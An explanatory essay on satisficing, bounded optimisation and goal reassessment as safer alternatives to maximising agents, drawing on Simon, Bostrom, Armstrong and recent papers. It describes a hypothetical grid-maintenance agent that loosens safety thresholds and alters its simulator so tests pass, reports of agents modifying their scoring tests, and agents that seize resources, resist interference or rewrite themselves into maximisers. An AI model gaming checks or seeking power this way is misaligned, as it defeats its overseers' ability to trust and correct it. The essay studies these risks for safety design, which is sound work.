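# Satisficing, bounded optimisation and goal reassessment as a route to safe general AI

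## Why a fixed objective is thought dangerous, and what is proposed instead

Much of the theory of artificial intelligence describes an intelligent system as one that is given an objective and pursues it as well as it can. Some researchers think this is a dangerous way to build a general AI, a system that can do roughly the full range of tasks people can. They would prefer a system that aims for a good enough result, works within limits, stops when it has gone too far, and occasionally reconsiders what its objective was for.

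### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives three examples: a thermostat, which pursues a temperature; a chess engine, which pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead; and a human being, who chooses and revises goals and may pursue them for decades. It argues that talk of goals and beliefs has become a useful way to predict what AI agents do, in reply to an old objection that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to whoever runs it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal.

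Goals conflict, and an agent needs some way to weigh them. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a talk, takes a chess program whose makers would also like it to play checkers, so that before it acts it has to weigh one game against the other. Economists handle this with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what will follow from an action, it works with an average. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

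$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

that is, the utility $U$ of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent does $a$. Suppose a small grocery order is sure to arrive and has utility 10, while a large one has an even chance of arriving (utility 24) or getting lost (utility 0). The large order has an expected utility of 12. A maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, places the large order. It would do the same if the figures were 10.001 and 10, because the rule pays no attention to the size of the margin, and much of the trouble comes from there.

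Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defines a final goal as one that an agent strives towards for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to a final one. If someone wants a full pantry for its own sake, the full pantry is a final goal and a trip to the shop is an instrumental goal.

### How a harmless goal could do harm

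Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so designers give the system a proxy, a measurable quantity to pursue instead. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent now does well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has risen. The example is hypothetical, though Marklund and colleagues liken it to recent reports of agents that modified the tests developers were using to score them. It illustrates Goodhart's law, which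 holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A clumsy agent with a bad proxy does little damage, but a capable maximiser can do a lot, because it gives no weight to whatever the proxy leaves out. If safety margins do not appear in the score, it will give up any amount of them for the smallest gain in something that does. Cutting them usually brings some gain, since most things compete for the same money, time and materials.

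A proxy objective that is wrong about a single outcome can lead to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains approach. The people in charge rate the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns and loses time) and 0 (both turn and crash). An agent that shares the first three ratings but rates the crash at 1 will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that in any world with finitely many states, none of which people rate as perfect, one wrongly rated state is enough for maximisation to end in the worst state. In a continuous world, a test can only check that the agent and humans nearly agree nearly everywhere, and some catastrophic proxy will pass however strict the test is.

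These theorems establish that such proxies exist but give no probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the proxy they construct for the continuous case is not particularly natural. Their restaurant example seems to me closer to ordinary life, and so more worrying.

An agent there buys the ingredients and prepares the meals, and its training has made it care about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Its objective includes everything its owners want. But if it weighs the two goals differently from its owners, the plan it rates best may be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

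The last step in the argument is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental ones, because electricity, money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis and included better technology among the instrumental goals. He added that an agent may find expansion not worth the effort if it lacks easy ways to gather resources or faces rivals of similar power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that adding a list of forbidden behaviour to the objective leads back to the problem of specifying the objective,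 since designers can get the list wrong too.

The standard example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and gives it the top goal of making paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be, which is his answer to the objection that anything so intelligent would see that this is a stupid thing to do. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and the philosophers Müller and Cannon have based an objection to the whole argument on this definition.

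Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Marklund and colleagues note that most recorded cases of a system exploiting its proxy have been benign, and that designers can usually repair the objective afterwards. Their theorem is about far more capable systems. Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or what people want, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. They show that, under certain conditions, a fully competent agent with a fixed proxy does worse than this baseline unless its designers have conveyed an impractical amount of information about their preferences. The designers would need to describe millions or billions of safe outcomes, because any single one will probably be unattainable.

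The result depends heavily on those conditions. The main theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so an agent that learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Trained systems, however, do generalise from case to case. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters of equal value, and argue that the amount of information needed is still prohibitive, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem gives good reason to think that competence can make a poor objective dangerous, but is weaker evidence that every objective people could actually produce would be poor enough for this to happen.

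### Four ideas in place of maximising

The alternative consists of four ideas that writers often treat as one: aim for enough, limit the optimisation, stop on overshoot, and reassess what the goal is for. A household example helps distinguish them. Suppose a family tells a system to stock the pantry, and the system uses the weight of food on the shelves as its proxy for success. A maximiser spends the family's savings on whatever weighs most for the money, probably flour, throws out the medicines to make room, and orders more the next week.

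**Aiming for enough** replaces "as much as possible" with a set level. The family settles on 40 kilograms, and any order that brings the shelves up to that amount will do. An agent that accepts any option reaching a set level is a satisficer, and the level is its aspiration level. The savings are now fairly safe, but the family may still get 40 kilograms of flour. Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice" in 1956, according to a footnote in *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026). *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) reports that AI safety researchers have argued for satisficing over unbounded maximisation, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends it, alone or combined with optimisation, for agents that must answer for their failures.

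**Limiting the optimisation** constrains how hard or how widely the system searches. The family might let it spend at most £100 a week, or choose only orders much like those they have placed before. The second limit largely solves the flour problem. With only the £100 limit and no level that counts as enough, the system spends £100 every week for ever. Cross and colleagues favour limits of this kind, and cite the quantilizer that Taylor proposed in 2016, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of the actions a trusted source would propose. Marklund and colleagues argue for constraints on capability, and the subtitle of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls for a "principled limit" on optimisation by general-purpose AI. A limit can also be a cap on the target, which is close to aiming for enough and is one reason people confuse the two approaches.

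**Stopping on overshoot** requires the system to detect that it has gone too far. It can overshoot the amount wanted, as when a supplier sends double and the shelves hold 70 kilograms. A satisficer that only tests for "at least 40" would not detect this. It can also pass the point where pursuing the proxy still helps, as when the weight on the shelves keeps rising and so does the weight of spoiled food in the bin. In either case the system should stop ordering. Marklund and colleagues recommend a related method, early stopping, in which designers let an agent learn from its environment only for a limited time. A fixed period is cruder than a check for overshoot because the designers have to guess in advance when the harm would begin.

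**Reassessing the purpose** means that the system stops acting and checks whether its current goal still serves the purpose behind it. The family wanted a full pantry so that it could eat without rushing to the shops. If everyone goes away for August, or a child develops an allergy to half the food, keeping exactly 40 kilograms in stock can be pointless, even if the system stays within budget and wastes nothing. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes Stuart Russell's version, an agent uncertain enough about its true objective that it lets humans switch it off. Bostrom, in his paperclip paper, suggested using a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. Häggström reports that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a sufficiently intelligent machine could not see that another goal was better and adopt it. Changing the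 target level is a smaller step than any of these. *Designing for Accountable Agents* holds that satisficing thresholds may need to move as conditions change, but a system could lower its threshold from 40 kilograms to 30 without reconsidering what the food is for.

A design may have any one of the four without the others. A thermostat has a set point, a target from which both too little and too much count as worse, and it switches the heating off when the room gets too warm, but it never reassesses whether the house needs heating. A chess engine playing against the clock has a strict time limit but still looks for the best move it can find in that time. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, rejects the term "satisficing" for its own approach, arguing that stopping at a level does not deal with Goodhart's law. A system could also reassess its goal on the first of every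 month and maximise without restraint until the next, in which case it would choose the right food for the family's pantry but spend all their money on it.

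## What satisficing means

Satisficing began as an account of how people make decisions. Economists in the 1950s described a person who knew every option, could rank every outcome and work out which option led to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that anyone makes such calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory suited to a creature with limited knowledge and ability to compute.

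### Simon's account

Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that any price above $15,000 is satisfactory and sell to the first buyer who offers one. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both pass this test, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon argued that the seller may not get to choose between them, because if offers come one at a time, the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that a two-way split can be a fair approximation to a finer scale if money beyond a certain point adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

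Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking whether another move would also mate. Simon tried this kind of search on two middle-game positions. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can legally be played in about $10^{24}$ ways, but examining fewer than 100 was enough when he looked only for clearly won positions.

The aspiration level rises when someone finds satisfactory options easily and falls when the search proves hard, so eventually some option will pass. Simon also described another response to failure, in which the searcher keeps the level and considers a wider range of options. He called a creature more persistent the more it relies on widening its search. The difference could matter a great deal in a machine. If the usual shop cannot supply 40 kilograms of food, the family's pantry system could settle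 for 30, or it could hold out for 40 and try suppliers and methods that nobody had in mind.

Simon also allowed for goals that have no common measure. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth, and can set a separate level for each. If an outcome $s$ has the values $V_1(s), V_2(s), \dots$ on the various goals, it is satisfactory when $V_i(s) \geq k_i$ for every $i$, where $k_i$ is the level for goal $i$. Separate levels are attractive for safety because exceeding the level for one goal cannot make up for falling below the level for another. The restaurant agent in Cross and colleagues' example had no separate level for customer satisfaction, and gave up on it because extra meals could make up for the loss.

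In his 1956 paper, Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise. He asked how simple a creature's way of choosing could be and still produce the main features of behaviour that psychologists observe.

### Three readings of the word

AI researchers use "satisficing" for at least three different designs, not all of which follow Simon's procedure. One is Simon's rule for stopping a search, under which the agent examines options in turn and takes the first that is good enough. In the second, the agent accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold, however it found that action. In the third, the agent values every outcome above a cap at exactly the cap, then maximises expected utility as usual.

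Armstrong's short LessWrong forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses "satisficing" to mean meeting a threshold. His example agent has a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, its expected number is nine, which meets the target. He describes an agent with a cap as a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which might obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

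A reader replying to Armstrong wrote the two designs as formulas. With $U$ as the number of paperclips and $E$ as the average over possible outcomes, they are

$$\text{threshold: } \min(E[U],\, 9) \qquad\qquad \text{cap: } E[\min(U,\, 9)].$$

The only difference is whether the agent takes the average before or after cutting off everything above nine. The reader's test case is a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips. The gamble will in practice never succeed, but the prize is so large that the expected number of paperclips is ten.

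| Option | $E[U]$ | Threshold: $\min(E[U], 9)$ | Cap: $E[\min(U, 9)]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| A $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ |

An agent with the threshold accepts the gamble, because it scores as well as nine certain paperclips. If the best certain option were eight paperclips, the agent would take the gamble instead and almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent with the cap chooses nine certain paperclips over the gamble, because it values a prize of $10^{101}$ paperclips no more than a prize of nine.

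The cap also has a weakness, as the middle row shows. A 90% chance of ten paperclips is worth 8.1 to this agent, a 99% chance is worth 8.91, and a 99.99% chance is worth 8.9991. Because the agent always gains a little from more certainty, it may take absurd precautions, checking, guarding and building spares long after any person would have stopped. The threshold has the opposite weakness, since it allows absurd risks. Which is worse depends on what the agent can do, and neither may matter much for an agent that can only order groceries.

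Another reader suggested giving an outcome the value 1 if it exceeds the level and 0 if it does not. The agent then maximises its probability of success. Unlike the cap, under which eight paperclips are nearly as good as nine, this rule gives no credit for a near miss, but it creates the same incentive to pursue certainty.

Under Simon's own test, unlike all of these, an option passes only if every one of its possible outcomes is satisfactory. The gamble on $10^{101}$ paperclips fails, and so does the 90% chance of ten. The agent doesn't calculate an average, so an enormous prize can't outweigh a tiny probability. In an uncertain world, though, perhaps no option will pass, and Simon acknowledged that his procedure did not guarantee a solution. One remedy is to lower the level that counts as satisfactory. Another is to ignore very unlikely outcomes, but someone then has to choose the probability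 cutoff.

A threshold also doesn't determine which action the agent takes when several pass. In the house sale, the order of the offers decides. A computer that can compare a thousand plans at once has no such order, and every plan above the threshold has the same score, so the designer must specify how to choose among them. A careless method could undo much of the benefit, because the plans that pass may include very drastic ones, such as becoming a maximiser.

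### Search costs and bounded optimality

A seller who accepts less than the highest conceivable price may still be maximising, because finding options takes time and money. In 1961 the economist George Stigler proposed treating these as costs like any other. Wall (2021) explains in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* that someone who chooses this way keeps searching until the expected benefit of searching further no longer covers the cost.

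Simon worked out something similar in an appendix on the house sale. The lowest price the seller should accept today is the amount they can expect on average by refusing today and acting as well as possible from tomorrow on. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept $15,000 or more. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,000 on average, because a third of the time they get $18,000, and otherwise they either accept $15,000 or refuse $12,000 and get an average of $15,000 the next day. So on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000.

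The seller is maximising, though the behaviour looks like satisficing. The seller takes the first offer that reaches an acceptable price, and lowers that price as the days go by. But the seller sets the price by maximising, so it changes when searching becomes easier. With ten days instead of three, the seller should start by holding out for about $17,900, while a satisficer who has decided that $15,000 is enough would still sell for $15,000. The difference matters for AI because computers keep getting faster and cheaper, so an agent that stops only because of the time and computation searching takes will search for longer and longer.

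Simon did not think real sellers could do this calculation, because it requires almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every later day. He expected them to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it roughly as they went, and he called this a more bumbling kind of rationality. Wall reports a stronger version of this objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that working out when to stop searching may take more knowledge and computation than choosing without any limits.

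Bounded optimality moves the calculation from the agent to its designer. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave the idea its standard definition in the 1990s. Take a machine $M$, the set $L_M$ of programs that can run on it, and the environment $E$ in which it will work. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility that the machine achieves when it runs program $l$. The definition takes account of slow thinking automatically: a chess program that finds a brilliant move after its time has run out has lost the game.

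The best program for a small computer may well be a satisficer in Simon's sense, one that takes the first acceptable option because it has no time to look at the rest. On a larger computer, the best program would search further. Bounded optimality also doesn't protect against a bad proxy. If $V$ measures the weight of food on the shelves, the bounded-optimal program buys as much flour as any program on that hardware could. Bounded optimality is easily confused with bounded optimisation, which deliberately limits an agent's target, effort or scope, whereas a bounded-optimal agent uses everything its limits allow.

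### Satisficers that learn

Simon's seller knows what an offer is worth, but an agent often learns the value of an action only by trying it. A small literature studies satisficing under these conditions, usually with the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. On each turn, the agent chooses one of several machines to play, each of which pays 1 or 0 with unknown probability.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. The agent gives machine $i$ the score

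$$n_i(\bar{r}_i - S),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has played the machine, $\bar{r}_i$ is the machine's average payout so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. It then plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose that one machine has paid out on 5 of 10 plays and another on 3 of 5. With a level of 0.7 the scores are −2 and −0.5, and the agent tries the less familiar machine. With a level of 0.3 they are 2 and 1.5, and it stays with the familiar one, even though that machine has the lower average. So the agent explores when nothing it knows is good enough, and becomes cautious once something is.

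There is some evidence that animals behave like this. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they could not expect to find enough food, and reliable ones when they could. A satisficer is therefore not necessarily cautious, because one that is below its level and sees no safe way to reach it may have good reason to gamble.

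Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one machine pays more often than the level requires, the agent will eventually play only machines that do. They also studied its regret, which is its total expected loss compared with playing the best machine from the start. For an agent that begins with no knowledge of the payouts, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of plays. But they argued that the satisficer's regret stays finite if its level lies midway between the payout rates of the best and second-best machines. They acknowledge that their proof relies on approximations, though their simulations agree with it.

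The finite-regret result supports satisficing less than it seems to. At that level, only the best machine is good enough, so satisficing and optimising amount to the same thing. Somebody also has to know roughly where to set the level. If it is lower, the agent may settle permanently on the second-best machine, and its regret will then grow forever. However, a designer who wanted the agent to accept a good enough result would not count this as a failure, because regret measures distance from the best, which a satisficer is not trying to reach.

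Shinriki and colleagues tested what happens when the level is too high. They simulated eight machines with random payout rates and set the level at 1.0, which only a machine that always paid could meet. The agent never settled on one machine, and its regret grew linearly. They then let the agent lower the level. The stronger the evidence that no other machine was better than the current favourite, the closer the level moved to the favourite's average. Over 1,000 runs, this agent had much less regret than the one with the fixed level, and less than another satisficing method.

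Their analysis also explains the restlessness. Adding $S$ to a version of the score that uses each machine's share of all plays, $\rho_i$, turns it into an estimate of the machine's payout:

$$q_i = (1 - \rho_i)\,S + \rho_i\,\bar{r}_i.$$

If the agent stops playing a machine, $\rho_i$ shrinks and the machine's estimate drifts back towards the aspiration level. In a simulation with an aspiration level of 0.6, the estimate for a machine that paid 20% of the time returned to 0.6 after the agent abandoned it, even though the agent still had all its data. An agent with an aspiration level that no machine can meet therefore keeps going back to machines that have already fallen short.

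In a simulated bandit problem, an agent that explores endlessly only loses points. An agent acting in the world would keep trying unfamiliar actions, which is nearly the opposite of what people hope for from a satisficer. Letting the level fall therefore seems a sensible precaution. But a very capable agent finds almost everything easy, so if the level could also rise, Simon's principle would keep raising it until the agent was hard to tell from a maximiser. The rule that Shinriki and colleagues used can lower the level but never raise it above its starting point, and a safety designer would probably want to keep this feature. Their tests covered only machines with fixed payout rates, and the earlier argument for finite regret does not apply when the level changes.

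Adjustable aspiration levels can also be unstable. Wall simulated organisations in which managers searched for improvements by Simon's method, adjusting both their aspiration levels and the number of options they considered. As the managers' decisions became more interdependent, the levels swung back and forth, sometimes below zero, and the managers searched so intensely that they risked destabilising the organisation.

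### Whether settling for less can be rational

Simon's satisficers settle for a good enough option because they cannot work out which one is best. Philosophers have asked whether settling could also be rational for someone who can work out the best option.

Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that a person of moderate desires could rationally and knowingly pass up the better of two options, even when doing so saves no effort and brings no later benefit. One of his examples is an office worker in the middle of the afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack but does not take one, feeling fine without it.

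Michael Byron replied in the 1990s that satisficing is rational only as a means to doing best overall. A seller who takes $16,000 and stops looking may have better things to do than show people round a house. The office worker may be saving an appetite for dinner, or may value not being someone who always wants more, and counting that value makes declining the snack the best choice. If the worker has no reason of this kind and admits that the snack would be better, it is hard to see what could make declining it rational.

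Slote's defenders can answer that the worker has some reason to take the snack, but that nobody has to act on every reason they have. This is plausible for a snack, but much less so for a doctor who could cure a patient completely with no extra trouble and decides that a partial cure is enough. Perhaps intuitions about moderation are reliable only when little is at stake, in which case they would be unreliable for a powerful AI.

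A machine such as a thermostat can work without meeting any philosopher's standard of rationality, but the dispute matters for an agent that can examine and change how it makes decisions. If Byron is right, such an agent will settle for "enough" only while doing so serves its larger goals. Once searching takes little effort and the better option is obvious, it has no reason to settle. If Slote is right, the agent could know that more was available and still rationally decline it. But Slote's view permits moderation without requiring it. The office worker could just as rationally have eaten the snack, so something besides rationality, such as a settled disposition that the designers gave it, would have to keep the agent within its limit.

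Byron's view is also more compatible with safe satisficers than it first appears, because the people who build an agent have goals too. If they suspect that their proxy is wrong, building an agent that settles for a good enough outcome may serve their goals best overall. But an agent that judges everything by the proxy doesn't share their reason for settling, unless it also doubts that the proxy is right.

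## Why a threshold alone does not make an agent stop

A threshold lets an agent stop looking for something better, but it does not require the agent to act modestly or to do nothing more once it has enough.

### Choosing among the actions that pass

In 2015 Armstrong described an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. Pressing the button alone is enough. But the agent could also write an enormous piece of fan fiction first, or send out a second machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, as long as it then pressed the button. It could even turn itself into a maximiser of something unrelated, because for almost any goal $v$, either a maximiser or a minimiser of $v$ will have some reason to press the button.

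All these plans meet the threshold, so they tie. A satisficer nearly always faces such a tie, but a maximiser seldom does because one plan usually scores highest.

In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong compares this agent with the satisficer most people imagine, which uses the least effort needed to achieve its goal, disturbs the world no more than necessary, and accepts failure if success would require a great disturbance. A threshold provides none of these features, and Armstrong advises anyone who wants them to define them and then program them.

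One of his readers suggested specifying the order in which the agent considers its options. The agent has a utility function $u$, a threshold $u_0$ and a list of possible actions, and takes the first action on the list that reaches the threshold. If the list runs from the least effort and harm to the most, an agent that has to keep a room at a certain brightness will try the curtains early on. It will come to launching a satellite that blocks the sun much later, and will almost certainly never reach a mission to destroy the sun. With $n(x)$ standing for the effort and harm that action $x$ involves, the ideal version of this agent solves

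$$\min_x\, n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \geq u_0.$$

The agent's choice is now well defined, but its safety depends on what $n$ measures. If $n$ measures only effort, the agent is safe only where harmful plans take more effort than harmless ones. Another reader pointed out that "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" may be nearly the same to a powerful agent, which might then choose whichever plan its search found first. If $n$ also measures harm, somebody has to write down what counts as harm, and an omission there is as dangerous as an omission from a proxy. The agent is also an optimiser again, because it looks for the lowest possible $n$. The reader who proposed the list would accept a rough ordering to keep the search quick, but a drastic plan may then appear early.

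Armstrong asked what a modest agent would look like to other agents. Another agent that maximises $v$ should gain little by converting the satisficer to its own goal or by bargaining with it, and should learn little about the future from the satisficer's existence. The satisficer should also neither effectively help an agent that maximises $u$ nor effectively resist one that minimises $u$.

An ordinary threshold agent fails the requirement about resistance badly, because it is moderate only while its goal is easy. As a reader noted, it does little while it is above its threshold, but if someone starts destroying its paperclips, it will use everything it has to stop them. Armstrong replied that he wanted the threshold itself to depend on how hard the goal was, because people look at what they can achieve, and what they would have to give up, before deciding what would be enough. This is close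 to Simon's aspiration level, which falls when a search proves difficult. Armstrong's criteria describe the behaviour he wants but not how to produce it. One of his rougher suggestions is a test in which designers offer the agent hypothetical destructive powers that it could use without giving anything up, and see whether it uses them.

### Checking for ever

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, instead of as many as possible. The AI makes them, counts them and gets the right total. But its sensors may be faulty, its memories may be false, or it may have hallucinated the whole production run. If another count would raise its confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, counting again has a higher expected utility than stopping, because the AI has no other goal that the time and materials could serve. Bostrom concluded that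 such an AI might always prefer to carry on, building more and more infrastructure, rather than halt.

An agent with a cap has the same incentive, but an agent with a threshold on expected utility avoids it, because a designer can set the threshold at 99% confidence. That agent then has the problem of the button and the cream cheese, because the threshold does not restrict what else it does while reaching 99%.

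Making the agent stay satisfied is also difficult. Armstrong considered adding a rule that expected utility must never fall below the threshold again. An agent with this rule might blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information it would never have to lower its estimate.

People rarely count things for ever, partly because recounting takes time away from their other goals. Giving an AI several goals does not necessarily help. Suppose it wants one designer suit, one designer handbag and one expensive watch. It can easily get all three, but any of them might be a fake, so it has three things to check. The extra goals restrain it only if at least one conflicts with using the whole planet for checking.

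A better reply is to limit the goal in time as well as in amount. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning itself would delay the milk, so the AI has no reason to do either.

A goal of delivering milk "as soon as possible" sets no time after which a delivery stops counting. Suppose that milk delivered straight away is worth 1 to the AI, milk delivered tomorrow is worth 0.01, and there is one chance in a thousand that the first delivery went wrong without the AI noticing. Checking, and bringing another bottle tomorrow if needed, would then be worth up to $0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$. This is tiny, but it is more than the AI would gain by stopping. If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, a bottle that arrives tomorrow is worth nothing, so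 once the ten minutes are over, checking cannot lead to anything the AI values.

An AI told to deliver milk within ten minutes has no incentive to keep checking after the deadline, provided its goal is the delivery itself. If its goal is to be certain that the milk arrived, it can keep increasing its certainty long afterwards. Before the deadline, the AI still gains from anything that makes the delivery more likely, such as forcing other cars off the road. A short deadline limits how much it can do, but many useful jobs take months.

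Goals that repeat are harder to assess. An AI that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year always has another year to prepare for, but it might still leave the planet alone. After thousands of recounts, the chance that it has miscounted is extremely small. Taking over the Earth is probably a greater risk to next year's paperclips, because it could cause a geological disaster or provoke people into fighting back successfully. This argument is reasonable for an AI that people could defeat. It becomes weaker as the AI becomes more powerful, because it then depends on comparing two minute probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

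### Becoming a maximiser, or building one

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. Armstrong begins with an inequality:

$$E[U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U] \;\geq\; E[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U].$$

A satisficer can generally expect to do better by becoming a maximiser, because it sometimes makes worse decisions than a maximiser would. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser find a strategy. If rewriting itself is simple, this may be the easier route.

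The argument shows that a satisficer may switch, but not that it has any reason to. Several readers objected that an agent whose present methods reach its target can keep using them. One reader then gave a case in which switching is the only way to succeed.

Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine is enough for her. A maximiser would turn them down. Before the coin toss, her expectations are

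$$\text{staying a satisficer: } \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9) = 8.5, \qquad \text{becoming a maximiser: } \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 9.$$

Only the second reaches her target, so she rewrites herself.

The reader admitted that the example was contrived, and it works only for a narrow range of targets. If Sally's target were 8.5, she could stay as she is, and if it were 9.5, becoming a maximiser wouldn't help. The example also requires her to make each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the show, she would plan to turn down the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong thought this made matters worse, because a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser. But it does so only when no lesser strategy will reach the target. If several strategies reach it, as another reader pointed out, the agent can still choose among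 them by whatever rule it used before.

An agent with a cap has no reason to become a maximiser. It values nine and ten paperclips equally, so it scores 8.5 whether it switches or not. It may even have a reason to refuse. Suppose the second prize were a 90% chance of twelve paperclips. A maximiser would expect 10.8 paperclips from this gamble and turn down the nine. The capped agent values the gamble at $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so switching would lower its score for the whole show from 8.5 to 8.05. Armstrong already counted this agent as a maximiser, and he and a reader who pressed the point agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology. The difference matters in practice because the capped agent won't turn itself into something that wants unlimited paperclips.

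Designers could prevent an agent from changing its own code, but it might then build a maximiser as a separate machine. Something much simpler could also be dangerous, such as a paperclip factory that makes copies of itself. Once the satisficer had its nine paperclips, it would have no reason either to keep the factory running or to shut it down. Armstrong thought that a rule against becoming or releasing a maximiser "or something similar" would be very tricky to write. One reader argued that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition, and would prefer modest requests that people were likely to grant. That seems right if the opposition could defeat the agent.

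Another suggestion was that a satisficer with several goals would be safer, because maximising one could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that two goals can be combined into one. If the agent needs at least $N_1$ of the first and $N_2$ of the second, it can use

$$U_3 = \min(U_1 - N_1,\; U_2 - N_2)$$

and aim for an expected $U_3$ of at least zero. The combined goal is in fact stricter than the two separate ones. Suppose that the agent needs an average of one unit of each good, and a coin toss will bring two units of one and none of the other. It meets both requirements on average, but it is certain to be short of something, and $U_3$ is −1 either way. The reader answered Armstrong that maximising such a combination is much harder than maximising one thing, and that an agent with hundreds of goals would find it difficult to neglect anything people care about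 completely. This is plausible if the goals cover most of what matters, but then the designers have to write them all down.

An upper limit deals with Armstrong's argument more directly. A reader proposed an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A maximiser that made millions of paperclips would raise the expected number far above 11, so this agent has good reason not to become one or build one. Sally would have no reason to switch either, because 8.5 and 9 are both within the limits. Armstrong later described agents with both lower and upper bounds, which do not generally turn into maximisers.

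Limits on the expected number of paperclips still allow long-shot gambles, as a plain threshold does. A one-in-a-million chance of releasing a machine that makes ten million paperclips has an expected total of ten, which is within the limits. Limiting the actual number would rule out this gamble, but an agent that maximised its chance of staying within those limits could again keep checking for ever. Both kinds of limit also apply only to paperclips, so an agent could still build a machine that maximises staples, provided it made about nine paperclips as well.

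### Keeping more outcomes open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that a threshold makes an agent safe. Turner and other colleagues had proved in 2021 that, for most goals, the optimal choice is to stay alive and keep options open. The 2022 paper extends this result from optimal choices to any decision rule that is easy to redirect by changing the goal, including satisficing.

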